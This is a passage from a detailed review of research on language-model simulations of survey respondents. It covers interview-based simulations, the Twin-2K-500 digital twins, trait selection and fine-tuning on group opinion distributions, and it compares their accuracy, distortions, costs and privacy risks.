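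Some of the compression also comes from giving a single best guess for each person, as any predictor does. A statistical classifier that used no language model had a relative standard deviation of 0.85, almost the same as the combined simulation.

Over-determination persists in a milder form even with the combined input, which is the richest. These simulations agreed with the person on 73 per cent of questions and with the profile-based simulation on 69 per cent. When they differed from the profile-based simulation, they were right 64 per cent of the time. However, people's own second-round answers matched the profile-based simulation only 60 per cent of the time, so the simulated people still stay too close to what their profiles predict.

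#### The older model gives a different picture

These gains depend on the model. GPT-4o hardly compressed answers when it had only a profile (relative standard deviation 0.94), and the real accounts in the combined input did not reduce that compression (0.91). Opus 5.5 was 3.5 to 4.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o on the GSS with every input, but it compressed answers far more when it had only a profile.

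GPT-4o's wider spread may be partly noise. Its interview simulations repeated only 79 per cent of their answers on a second run, about as many as people do. But a simulation's answers can change because its predictions about the person are uncertain, whereas people sometimes change their minds or misread a question.

#### Experiments and games

The five experiments compare participants who read different versions of a scenario. In one, people imagined themselves as typists and decided whether to offer a potential client a free sample of their work. Those in a weak bargaining position offered it more often. The effect was 0.33 standard deviations among the participants and 1.62 in the combined simulations. A researcher who planned the study from the simulated effect would recruit 8 people per condition instead of the 145 needed. Across the experiments, only about a third of the inflation in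 effect sizes came from too little spread within conditions. The rest came from exaggerated differences between conditions, which more variety within conditions would not correct.

The hyper-rationality score counts only errors in the direction of higher earnings, averaged over the five games. The human figure of 0.013 is how far people moved in that direction between the two rounds. Most of the combined simulations' excess comes from the common pot, where keeping one's money pays best. The simulations contributed 56 per cent of their money, compared with 74 per cent for people. In the prisoner's dilemma, 64 per cent of participants cooperated, and the combined input came closer to that rate (70 per cent) than profiles did (98 per cent), but the score does not include this improvement.

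#### When only the totals matter

A researcher who needs only the response distribution may not need simulated people. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public GSS of 2022 on 132 shared questions. On average, 7.1 per cent of answers would have to change for the public GSS to match the participants' distribution, compared with 10.6 per cent for the combined simulations. But the public GSS doesn't distinguish between individuals. Predicting that every participant would give its most common answer was right only 56.3 per cent of the time.

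### Information or training?

Opus 5.5 had no training on the participants' answers. To find out how much such training would add, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. The training data therefore included other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test.

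They also trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that adds up many small sets of yes-or-no rules. The trees used the survey answers and the profile but not the interviews.

| GSS accuracy | Profile only | Rich input |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, prompted | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | – | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | 62.2% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 62.1% | 72.6% (no interviews) |

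Training did little for a model given only the five-attribute profile. Two very different methods, each with hundreds of labelled answers per question, both reached only about 62 per cent. This suggests that the five attributes contain little more information about a person's answers, and that no prompt or model will do much better with them alone. Giving the fine-tuned model the interviews and surveys added 13 points, while fine-tuning a model that already had them added about 6.

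Information about the person matters more than fine-tuning, but the two work well together. The fine-tuned model with rich input closed 77 per cent of the accuracy gap between the prompted profile and the retest, and a median of 69 per cent of the eight distortion gaps. With the profile alone, fine-tuning closed a median of 28 per cent of the distortion gaps. It weakened the excessive correlations but barely changed the spread of answers, which rose from 0.70 to 0.71 of the human standard deviation.

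However, a model has to be able to read the interviews to benefit from them. When Park and colleagues converted the transcripts into numerical summaries and gave the decision trees these instead of the survey answers, accuracy was 61.6 per cent, no better than with the profile. Opus 5.5 reached 69.4 per cent with the same transcripts.

Fine-tuning also produced errors. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model reduced the average error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It also contributed too much, putting 90 per cent of its money into the common pot. In the experiments, its median effect was exactly the human size, but its effect was twice the human size in one study and absent in another where people showed a clear effect.

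Fine-tuning also needs labelled answers to every target question, which a researcher with a new question does not have. The decision trees needed about 200 people's answers to a question to match Opus 5.5, which used the interview and no labelled answers. Someone who has already surveyed 200 people may not need a simulation, unless they want to fill in missing answers for a larger panel. The training also required linking each person's answers to their own account, whereas fine-tuning on group distributions needs only published totals.

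### How firm the results are

Before the study, Park and colleagues filed an original plan, or preregistration, that covered the interview, the profile, the self-description and random guessing. Their main prediction was that interviews would do best, which held for the GSS and the Big Five but not for the games. They later added the survey and combined inputs, the fine-tuned models and all the distortion measures. They also departed from the plan by removing the 27 overlapping questions, although this made the test harder for the interviews. The best-known new figures, 72.8 per cent accuracy and a 53.5 per cent reduction in distortion, are therefore exploratory.

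The test also favours the method because the surveys and interviews cover much the same topics as the questions. Park and colleagues say that interviews about fashion would not be worth collecting to predict exercise habits. Digital twins from Columbia University, built from more than 500 earlier answers, barely improved on profiles. This may be because researchers tested them on 19 new studies instead of on more questions from the same surveys.

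Five of the researchers have a financial interest in the results. Three cofounded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, a fourth holds shares in it, and a fifth cofounded a similar company. The team collected the data and did the first analyses before either company was founded, but made the revisions afterwards.

### What real accounts cost

Participants received $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, $30 for the second round, and up to $10 in winnings each time. These payments came to about $120,000 for 1,458 people in the first round and 1,052 in the second, before winnings and recruitment fees.

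Once the accounts exist, an answer from Opus 5.5 costs 0.3 cents at list prices with the interview and 0.8 cents with the combined input, compared with about 12 cents for a participant's answer in the second round. At those rates, researchers would have to ask each simulated person roughly 550 questions to recover the initial $60, so the investment makes sense for a panel that many studies will use but not for a single questionnaire.

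The privacy risk is harder to estimate. A two-hour life story can identify the person who told it even after a program has replaced the names, and this interview script asks about arrests, debts, illness and drug use. Park and colleagues spent more than six months developing the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board. They told participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more about them than current ones. Participants have 25 years to withdraw their data. In the Stanford HAI article, Park compares a simulation of a person to genomic data and argues that it should belong to that person.

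The researchers have therefore not released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and participants' consent limits all the data to academic use. The code is public, and other academics can apply for the survey answers and the simulated responses. They can use these to recheck the scores, but they would have to conduct their own interviews to test another model.

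## Digital twins built from 500 earlier answers

In Park and colleagues' study, surveys predicted people's answers about as well as interviews did, and surveys are much easier to collect and share. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions, and the first digital twins built from it. A larger Columbia University team later brought the same people back for 19 more studies and ran those studies on their twins too. The twins did far worse than people had hoped based on the interview results.

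### From questionnaire to prompt

Toubia and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, aiming for a sample that matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants completed three questionnaires about a week apart and a fourth two weeks later. The four questionnaires took about 2 hours and 25 minutes in total. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first questionnaire, 2,058 finished all four.

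The 500 questions are in the first three questionnaires. Of these, 279 come from personality tests, 85 test reasoning and knowledge, 34 measure economic preferences such as patience and dislike of risk, and 14 are demographic. Another 48 come from 16 classic experiments on errors of judgement, and 40 ask whether the participant would buy a particular product at the price shown. The fourth questionnaire repeats the experiments and the product questions to measure how consistently people answer them.

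To build the prompt, a program lists in plain text every question the person saw, the options and the person's choice. The researcher then adds the new questions. The text for all 500 answers is about 128,000 characters long, or roughly 32,000 tokens at the usual four characters per token.

For their first test, Toubia and colleagues withheld the experiments and product questions, built each twin from the other 412 answers, and had GPT-4.1-mini answer the 88 questions they had withheld. They scored each answer by its distance from the person's:

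$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{|\text{twin's answer}-\text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for a person who answered 5 scores $1-1/6=0.83$. On a yes-or-no question, it scores 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

The twins averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy and people's own repeated answers 81.7 per cent. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 88 per cent. Random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, or 72 per cent after the same normalization, so the twins' 88 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. They closed 56 per cent of the gap between random guessing and people's own repeated answers. Toubia and colleagues tried about a dozen set-ups, including another model, a reasoning step, a summary in place of the full record and some fine-tuning, and all scored between 67.9 and 71.9 per cent. They did not test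 twins with only a demographic profile, so the result doesn't show how much the other answers contributed.

On some questions, nearly all the twins gave the same response, even though each prompt contained hundreds of answers that distinguished one person from the others. About 45 per cent of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but prevented a flu that kills 10 per cent of patients. Only 4 per cent of the twins refused it. In a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery, people were split, but every twin chose the safer one.

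### Nineteen studies with the same people

Classic experiments are also a poor test because published accounts of them are probably in the models' training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore ran 19 studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using a mix of established, unpublished and entirely new designs. The topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation, online privacy, luxury goods and redistribution. In total, 1,784 members of the panel took part, most in several studies, and completed 13,506 questionnaires.

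Before collecting the data, Peng and colleagues registered 164 outcomes and how they would score them, but did not predict how well the twins would do. GPT-4.1 then filled in the same questionnaires as each person, with that person's 500 earlier answers in the prompt. Each twin saw the same version of every question as its human counterpart.

The table includes the comparison that the first test lacked. The demographic persona contains only the 14 demographic facts, and the empty persona contains nothing about the person.

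| | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic persona | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. The empty persona's accuracy was within 0.014 of the full twins' accuracy.

The correlations improved more. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the people's, which shows whether people who answer higher than others have twins that do so too. The correlation was about a third higher for full twins than for demographic personas. But it was still only 0.197, which means that the full twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variance in people's answers. Some of that doesn't come from information about the person. Participants in different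 experimental conditions saw different questions, and the model's answers vary with the questions, so even the empty persona has a correlation of 0.080.

The twins were also inaccurate as a group. Their mean answer was, on average, 0.352 standard deviations from the human mean. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying about ten people would give an estimate of similar quality.

### How a twin can be accurate without being individual

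Peng and colleagues explain the difference between accuracy and correlation with an example of two people who have similar demographics. One rates their feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7, and the other rates it at 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each simulated answer is one point off, so accuracy is 0.83 either way, but only the full twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

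This happened with the real answers to that question. Full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues chose this outcome because the contrast was unusually sharp.

The accuracy score also favors answers near the middle of the scale. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A simulation that always answers 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75, about the same as the full twins. A simulation that answers at random over the whole scale has the right spread, but it is off by a third on average and scores only 0.67. As with Simulation A, the simulation with no variety scores higher.

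Correlation has the opposite weakness because it ignores the level and spread of the answers. Twins could all answer two steps too high, or differ from each other only slightly, and still correlate perfectly with people. This is acceptable if a company wants to know which customers are likelier to buy a product, but not if it wants to know how many will buy it.

Peng and colleagues also compare standard deviations, and propose that twins will no longer be too uniform when the ratio of their standard deviation to people's approaches 1. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. But a ratio of 1 would not be enough, since Simulation B reaches it with pure noise. If the twins' answers varied as much as people's but still correlated with them at only 0.2, 96 per cent of the twins' variance would be unrelated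 to the answers of the people they copy.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors after seeing the results, so the five distortions they describe are exploratory. They call the narrow spread *insufficient individuation*. As further evidence of it, they measured the distance between answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The full twins' answers were 0.252 from those of the people they copied but only 0.175 from the empty persona's, so they had not moved far from the model's default.

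Full twins were even closer to demographic personas, at 0.132, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign of stereotyping. Scimex's news release on the study's publication in *Science Advances*, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, gives the example of a twin that answers like an average woman rather than like the woman it copies.

These distances are weaker evidence than they seem. All the simulated answers come from the same model and share its tendencies, while a person's answer also reflects moods, mistakes and private reasons that no prompt contains. If 500 earlier answers reveal little about a new question, even an ideal prediction will be closer to another prediction than to the person's actual answer.

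One of the 19 studies, on hidden fees and surcharges, shows stereotyping more directly. Among both people and twins, conservatives supported price regulation less than liberals did, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. The simulation thus relied too much on ideology, despite all the other information in the prompt. The twins' views on which fees are fair also varied less than people's did.

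The remaining distortions have more to do with whose answers the twins get wrong, and in which direction. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern Peng and colleagues call *representation bias*. The accuracy score may explain part of this pattern, because people who avoid the ends of the scale are easier to match closely. The twins also had *ideological biases*. Their answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less objection to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising than the answers of their human counterparts.

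The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. The twins' answers showed factual knowledge that their human counterparts lacked, and they avoided some common errors of judgement. The pattern was less clear in published experiments. People stuck with a green energy plan more often when it was the default, but a default made no difference to their choices about organ donation. The twins showed a default effect for organ donation but not for the energy plan. The organ-donation experiment is famous and its published effect is strong, so GPT-4.1 apparently reproduced the published result instead of the participants' behaviour.

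### Why the interview study looks better

Simulations based only on a profile predict people's answers less accurately than people repeat their own answers. The richest simulations by Park and colleagues closed about two thirds of that gap, but the Columbia twins were barely more accurate than simulations based on a profile. The two studies differ in several ways, and researchers have tested some of these differences.

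Part of the contrast comes from how the studies measure success. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of the interview study correlated answers across questions for each participant, while their own study correlated answers across participants for each question. The first method makes it much easier to score well, because giving everyone the typical answers already produces a high correlation. But the revised interview study also allows a comparison across participants, and there its richest simulations reached 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers, more than three times the Columbia average.

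Interviewing people instead of surveying them is unlikely to be the reason, since the two inputs did equally well for Park and colleagues.

Peng and colleagues tried several models, and the choice made little difference. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on their own dataset. The best overall was GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, with its temperature lowered from 0.7 to 0, which raised the correlation to 0.232. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour, did worse. All of these models are older than the Opus 5.5 that Park and colleagues used, so a newer one might do better.

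The best-supported explanation is how closely the input relates to the question. Both teams trained boosted decision trees, which involve no language model, to predict answers from personal information. On the General Social Survey, adding people's other survey answers raised the trees' accuracy from 62 to 73 per cent. On the Columbia outcomes, adding the 500 answers to the demographics barely raised accuracy, and even after training on 650 people, the correlation between predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. Most of the difference must therefore come from how well the earlier answers predict the new ones, not from how a language model uses them. The Columbia questionnaires included many personality and cognitive tests, which may be of little use for predicting how someone reacts to a digital certificate for a handbag.

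Similarly, the transcripts in the interview study helped to predict survey answers but did not help with the economic games, which they hardly covered.

It is harder to tell whether the model's familiarity with the survey questions also matters. Decades of published results from the General Social Survey may have taught models which attitudes go together, but the organ-donation result shows that familiarity can also mislead. A cleaner test would give the 19 Columbia studies to both the people Park and colleagues interviewed and the simulations of those people, but neither team has done this.

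The Columbia participants answered the new questions only once, so the twins' accuracy can't be compared with how consistently people repeat their own answers. If a question has a reliability of $\rho$, even a simulation that predicted each person's average answer exactly would correlate only $\sqrt{\rho}$ with the answers people gave on one occasion. For the economic games, where the retest correlation was 0.44, that limit is 0.66. Noisy questions may explain some of the low correlations, but a limit near 0.2 would require answers that were almost entirely noise.

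### Choosing the answers that matter

If most of the 500 answers are irrelevant to a given question, leaving them out may help. Peng and colleagues found that a summary of about 13,000 characters, a tenth the length of the full record, did about as well as the record itself, but they used the same summary for every task.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used a language model to identify which earlier answers matter for a particular task. The model reads the new questions, but not anyone's answers to them, and proposes traits that might affect the decision. It then finds each person's earlier answers about those traits. The researchers run the simulation with and without each trait and keep only the traits that improve its predictions. Finally, the model writes a rule for when each trait should count and in which direction.

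They tried this on the 40 product questions in Twin-2K-500. The procedure learned from 20 people and 20 products, and the test used 30 other people and the other 20 products, 600 decisions in all. The procedure proposed six traits and kept two: restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands. These two traits used seven earlier answers in total.

In one case, a person had reported avoiding brands that everybody buys, and the model had to predict whether they would buy a pack of Great Value chicken wings, a supermarket brand, for $12.98. The model wrongly predicted a purchase when given the full record, but correctly predicted a refusal when given the seven answers and the rule.

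People had answered the product questions twice, so Deng and colleagues scored the predictions against each round:

| Share of purchase decisions predicted correctly | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, full record | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, seven answers and the rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4, full record | 60.5% | 60.8% |

The selected answers raised the small model's score by 5 to 7 points, to within the margin of error of the larger model in the same family. People gave the same answer in both rounds 85 per cent of the time, and most of the gap between the small model's score and that figure remains.

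Part of the improvement may come from better predictions about people in general, rather than about each individual. A rule about prices and brands could help the model judge which products people tend to turn down, whoever is answering. Deng and colleagues did not compare their method with an empty or demographic persona on this task, but one of their follow-up checks suggests that this general effect matters. A decision tree trained on the same two traits and on facts about the products was right 68.5 per cent of the time. With a different person's trait scores, it was still right 65.2 per cent of the time, so using the right person's scores added only about 3 points.

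The method also failed on the classic experiments in the dataset. Deng and colleagues tested nine traits there, and none measurably improved on a prompt with no personal information. They claim only that the method works within the pricing task.

Selection shrinks the prompt from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred words, but it requires real answers to similar questions (400 purchase decisions in this case) and a new search for every type of task.

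### Existing records and psychometric checks

Long-running household panels and companies' customer records already contain hundreds of answers per person, so researchers could build twins without running a new survey. But these records were not designed for this purpose, and only a few of the old questions may relate to each new one. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests one approach to this problem, giving GPT-5.4 a profile and further information retrieved by matching words. The simulations were more reliable for response distributions than for individual answers. The best predictor of whether a simulation matched the person was how much people's answers to the question varied, followed by the number of answer options. Presumably the simulations did best on questions where most people agree, which have the least individual variation to reproduce.

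Researchers can also use psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, to check whether a test measures the same thing in twins as in people. A twin might match many of a person's answers while scores on a personality test lose their usual connection to behaviour, or keep it for the wrong reasons. One of the Columbia studies checked this for a scale of consumer minimalism, the preference for owning few things, and found that high scorers preferred sparsely furnished apartments among both people and twins. This is useful for developing questionnaires, but the wording alone might lead a model to connect the two. A simulation can also make such connections too strong, as happened with the European respondents of Suchecki and Florès.

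In another of the studies, participants and their twins wrote about gratitude or about a loss of control. Each person's text resembled their own twin's more than that of a twin picked at random. The twins' writing therefore reflects some personal information, but the result does not show that a twin would report feeling as grateful as the person did.

### What the answers cost and what they save

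Toubia and colleagues paid $37 to each person who finished all four questionnaires, or about $76,000 for the 2,058 participants, before fees and payments to those who dropped out. Other researchers can now download the answers for free. Privacy is easier to protect than with life stories, since most of the data are multiple-choice answers. The Columbia team withholds the participants' Prolific identifiers, so outsiders can ask the twins about a new subject but cannot check the twins' answers against the participants' own.

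Most of the cost of running the twins is for tokens. At 32,000 tokens per prompt, one pass through the 13,506 questionnaires of the Columbia studies requires about 430 million tokens of personal records. The short summaries would cut this to about 44 million. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) reran all 19 studies, generated 5,700 sets of answers from the twins, and put the cost per respondent far below that of a paid human panel.

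Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins ranked people about as well as decision trees trained on 180 participants' answers to the same question, but were only about as accurate as trees trained on 75 participants' answers. Since twins need no answers to the new question, they can give a rough first idea of who might respond more strongly to something before fieldwork begins.

Twins could also supplement a human survey instead of replacing it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines this with 12 comparisons from the Twin-2K-500 experiments. The researcher asks some people and their twins the same question, measures how far off the twins are, and uses this to correct the answers of other twins whose human counterparts were not asked. The possible gain depends on the correlation $r$ between twins and people. With unlimited extra twins and the best possible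 weighting, the variance of an estimated average falls by a fraction $r^2$. At the Columbia average of about 0.2, that is 4 per cent, which would make a survey of 1,000 people as precise as one of about 1,040. Every extra twin would first need a real person's answers to 500 questions.

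## Fine-tuning on the opinion distributions of groups

Fine-tuning on group opinion needs only aggregate results, such as the share of Southerners or Democrats who chose each option in past surveys, whereas the Columbia twins needed 500 answers from each person simulated. The prompt stays as short as a bare profile, but training changes how the model responds to it. The main example is SubPOP, a dataset that Suh and colleagues built from American polls to teach models how a group's answers are distributed across the options.

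### From survey totals to a training signal

Each training example consists of a question, a group and that group's measured response distribution. Suh and colleagues took the questions from 53 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel, which also supplied the tests for the life-story methods. They left out questions that depended on an earlier answer or had more than ten options, and used GPT-4o to reword questions that made little sense on their own. For each of the remaining 3,229 questions, they used Pew's survey weights to compute the response distributions of 22 groups. The resulting dataset contains about 70,000 distributions and is 6.5 times the size of earlier ones.

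Members of a group share a single attribute, such as living in the South, earning less than $30,000 or being an atheist. The prompt gives this attribute as an answered question (which part of the United States do you live in? South), followed by the survey question with its options labelled A, B, C and so on. The probabilities the model gives the letters are its predicted response distribution, so there is no need to sample individual answers.

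The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real distribution and the predicted one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_a p_H(a)\,\ln\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

Here $p_H(a)$ is the share of the group that chose option $a$, and $p_\theta(a)$ is the probability the model gives it. The loss is zero when the two distributions match. It grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that some people chose approaches zero, so training strongly discourages the model from leaving out minority opinions. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all questions and groups.

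Take the five-point question from the first section, on which the group's answers divide 10/20/40/20/10, and suppose the model predicts 5/10/70/10/5. The loss is

$$2(0.1)\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05}+2(0.2)\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7}=0.192$$

A model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is $p_\theta(a)-p_H(a)$, which is 0.30 for the middle option, −0.10 for its neighbours and −0.05 for the ends. Subtracting these slopes from the scores changes the prediction to about 6/13/61/13/6 and cuts the loss to 0.093. In practice, training changes the network weights that produce the scores, so a step for one question also changes the predictions for others, which is how the model can improve on questions it has never seen.

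Suh and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

### Whole distributions or single answers

A simpler approach is to train the model on each group's most common answer. In the example, the target would then be 0/0/100/0/0, and training would raise the middle option above 70 per cent instead of lowering it. This would tend to produce Simulation A, in which everybody answers 3.

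Suh and colleagues compared the two approaches on the small model Llama-2-7B. They also tried copying each question 50 or 100 times and giving each copy one answer, in proportion to the real responses. If 40% of people chose answer 3, for example, 40 of 100 copies would have that answer. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance on two sets of questions kept out of training, OpinionQA (the collection of about 500 Pew questions) and 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS).

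| Training target | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on single answers does little harm if the rare answers are included, but discarding everyone who disagrees with the majority is harmful. With enough copies of a question, each paired with one person's answer, the loss is lowest at the same distribution as when training on the group's distribution directly.

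### How much the distance falls

The full test used four base models and compared training with several alternatives. Three were prompts that described the group in different formats. A fourth prompt gave the model the group's real distributions on the five most similar training questions and asked it to write out the distribution for a new question. The table shows the best of these prompts for each model.

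| | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, trained | GSS, best prompt | GSS, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Human floor | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Training cut the distance by 32 to 40 per cent on OpinionQA and by 34 to 42 per cent on the GSS. The paper's abstract reports "up to 46%", but these distances do not reproduce that figure. Training removed 41 to 50 per cent of the avoidable error, which is the distance above the human floor. The gain is much larger than the one the original Anthology stories achieved over profile prompts, but the best trained model is still about three times as far from the real distributions as a second sample of people would be.

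The starting point was also low, since Llama-2-7B barely beat a uniform guess before fine-tuning, and a uniform guess scores 0.178 on OpinionQA. The largest and newest of the four models started best and gained least on that test, so these percentages may not apply to current models.

Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, an earlier method in which several models, each trained on text from a different community, propose answers and another model chooses among them. It found the group's most common answer more often than prompting did, with an error rate of 55.6 per cent instead of 72.7. But it was worse than prompting at reproducing the group's distribution of answers, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285, far worse than the uniform guess.

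Fine-tuning can largely correct the overconfidence of a chat model, though the correction holds up less well on a different survey. Before training, Llama-2-7B-chat had a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA because it put most of its probability on one letter. Training reduced the distance to 0.109, nearly as good as the base version. On the GSS, the trained chat model had a distance of 0.148, against 0.121 for the base version.

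It's harder to say how much of the improvement comes from restored variety, because Suh and colleagues don't report the average and the spread separately. But the training loss, unlike a prompt, directly rewards the right spread.

### New groups, topics and surveys

A model is useful only if it works on questions or groups outside its training data, since survey results already exist for those in it. The GSS test shows that training on Pew's questions helps with another institution's questionnaire. Within OpinionQA, Llama-2-7B improved on all 14 surveys. The distance fell by 67 per cent on trust in science but by only 24 per cent on guns, and none of the training surveys was devoted to guns.

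The model also improved on age groups, although none appeared in the training data. Training removed 38 to 55 per cent of the error above the human floor for the four age groups, about as much as for the groups it had trained on. The improvement was smallest for people of "other" race (28 per cent) and Orthodox Christians (30 per cent). People of "other" race have very different backgrounds, so a model can infer little from the label.

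These gains might come from predicting Americans in general better, not from using the group label. Suh and colleagues checked by giving the model the wrong label. If the model uses the label, its prediction for postgraduates should fit people with little schooling badly and people with a college degree better. The trained model showed this pattern across six levels of education, including four missing from its training data, but the untrained model did not. The paper reports these results only in colour charts, so it is hard to tell whether the trained model exaggerates the differences.

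Another open question is what happens when attributes combine, because each training group is defined by one attribute and a simulated respondent usually has several. Suh and colleagues note that they did not explore such combinations.

### One adapter for each attribute

Yong Cao and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for whole countries at about the same time as Suh and colleagues worked on groups within the United States. They trained a model on the probabilities of the first answer token, using data from the World Values Survey. Training one model on many populations risks averaging them together. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which uses 21 questions from the same survey, reports in its subtitle that both assistant training and survey fine-tuning "erase cross-cultural variance".

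A separate team, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, tried to avoid this with a method called PARADE. It has an adapter for each value of eight attributes: gender, age group, country, religion, education, marital status, employment, and urban or rural residence. To simulate a married Catholic woman in rural Poland, the program adds the adapters for each of her attributes to the model's original weights $W$:

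$$\widetilde{W}=W+\Delta W_{\text{task}}+\sum_{d}w_d\,\Delta W_{d}$$

Here $\Delta W_d$ is the adapter for her value of attribute $d$, and $w_d$ is the learned weight of that attribute. Cao and colleagues trained the task adapter on questions with randomly chosen answers so that it would learn the answer format but not opinions.

Eight attributes with five values each make 390,625 possible profiles but need only 40 attribute adapters. The program can also assemble profiles that never occurred in training, as long as each value did. But the method assumes that the effects of attributes add up. If being young changes opinions in one country and not in another, a simple sum may miss it. Cao and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

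Unlike SubPOP, PARADE learns from individual respondents' answers. The results on the World Values Survey with Ministral-3-8B, one of the three models, show how much the outcome of such training can vary. Both error columns are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Exact answers | Average error per person | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37.0% | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Profile in the prompt | 38.9% | 0.302 | 0.233 |
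| Invented backstory | 37.8% | 0.323 | 0.224 |
| One shared adapter | 47.9% | 0.308 | 0.306 |
| CuMA, which chooses among adapters by demographics | 49.4% | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| PARADE | 47.7% | 0.293 | 0.131 |

The Wasserstein distance and the average error per person, shown in the last two columns, are equal when a simulation gives everybody the same answer to a question, because every real answer has to move to that one point. They are identical in the first row and almost identical for the shared adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning thus raised the share of exact answers by 11 points but left the simulated population nearly uniform, with a worse distribution than a simple profile prompt gave. A likely reason is that the simulation keeps only the option the model returns and ignores the probabilities behind it.

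PARADE's distributions were closer to the real ones, at about the same accuracy. Its Wasserstein distance was 20 to 37 per cent below that of the best alternative across the three models. The 52.8 per cent reduction reported in the abstract is for KL divergence and is the best case; for another model the reduction was 10 per cent. The advantage over backstories also depended on the test. On SocioBench, a second collection of survey questions, invented backstories gave Ministral a slightly lower distance than PARADE did (0.163 against 0.172), without any training.

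Two people with the same eight attributes still get exactly the same model. Any difference between their answers has to come from chance.

### A European model and two untrained rivals

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes an open-weight model fine-tuned on the largest training set, which has more than 12 million group distributions from about 40 countries. Imam founded the firm that owns the data and sells the resulting product. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results because the fine-tuned weights, the training data and even the names of the data sources are secret. Imam also reports only one training run.

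The model has an easier task than SubPOP's because it receives the national result for a question and predicts how far a group departs from it. Imam measures error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to another option. On 278 questions kept out of training, the trained model's error was 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for giving every group the national result and 5.1 per cent for a statistical model that adds each group's usual departure. Most of the accuracy comes from the national result, since European groups differ from their country's average by only a few points on a typical question. Without a reference figure, the model predicted that 45 per cent of passengers affected by a planned metro closure would change their behaviour, compared with 12 per cent when it had one. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody can say which prediction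 is closer, but without the reference figure the answers hardly depended on how long the delay was.

Imam also gave the same input to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training:

| | Trained model | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on opinion surveys | 0.0608 | 0.0616 | 0.0607 |
| Error on new questions | 0.0468 | 0.0369 | 0.0331 |
| Direction of group differences right | 84.3% | 82.9% | 80.9% |

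On surveys of the kind it had trained on, the specialized model did about as well as both Claude models. Its small lead in predicting the direction of group differences is within the margin of error and comes partly from the scoring. The Claude models answered in whole percentages, which often put a group exactly at the national figure, and Imam counted those answers as half right. On new questions, the Claude models, which lacked this training, had errors 21 and 29 per cent lower than the specialized model's.

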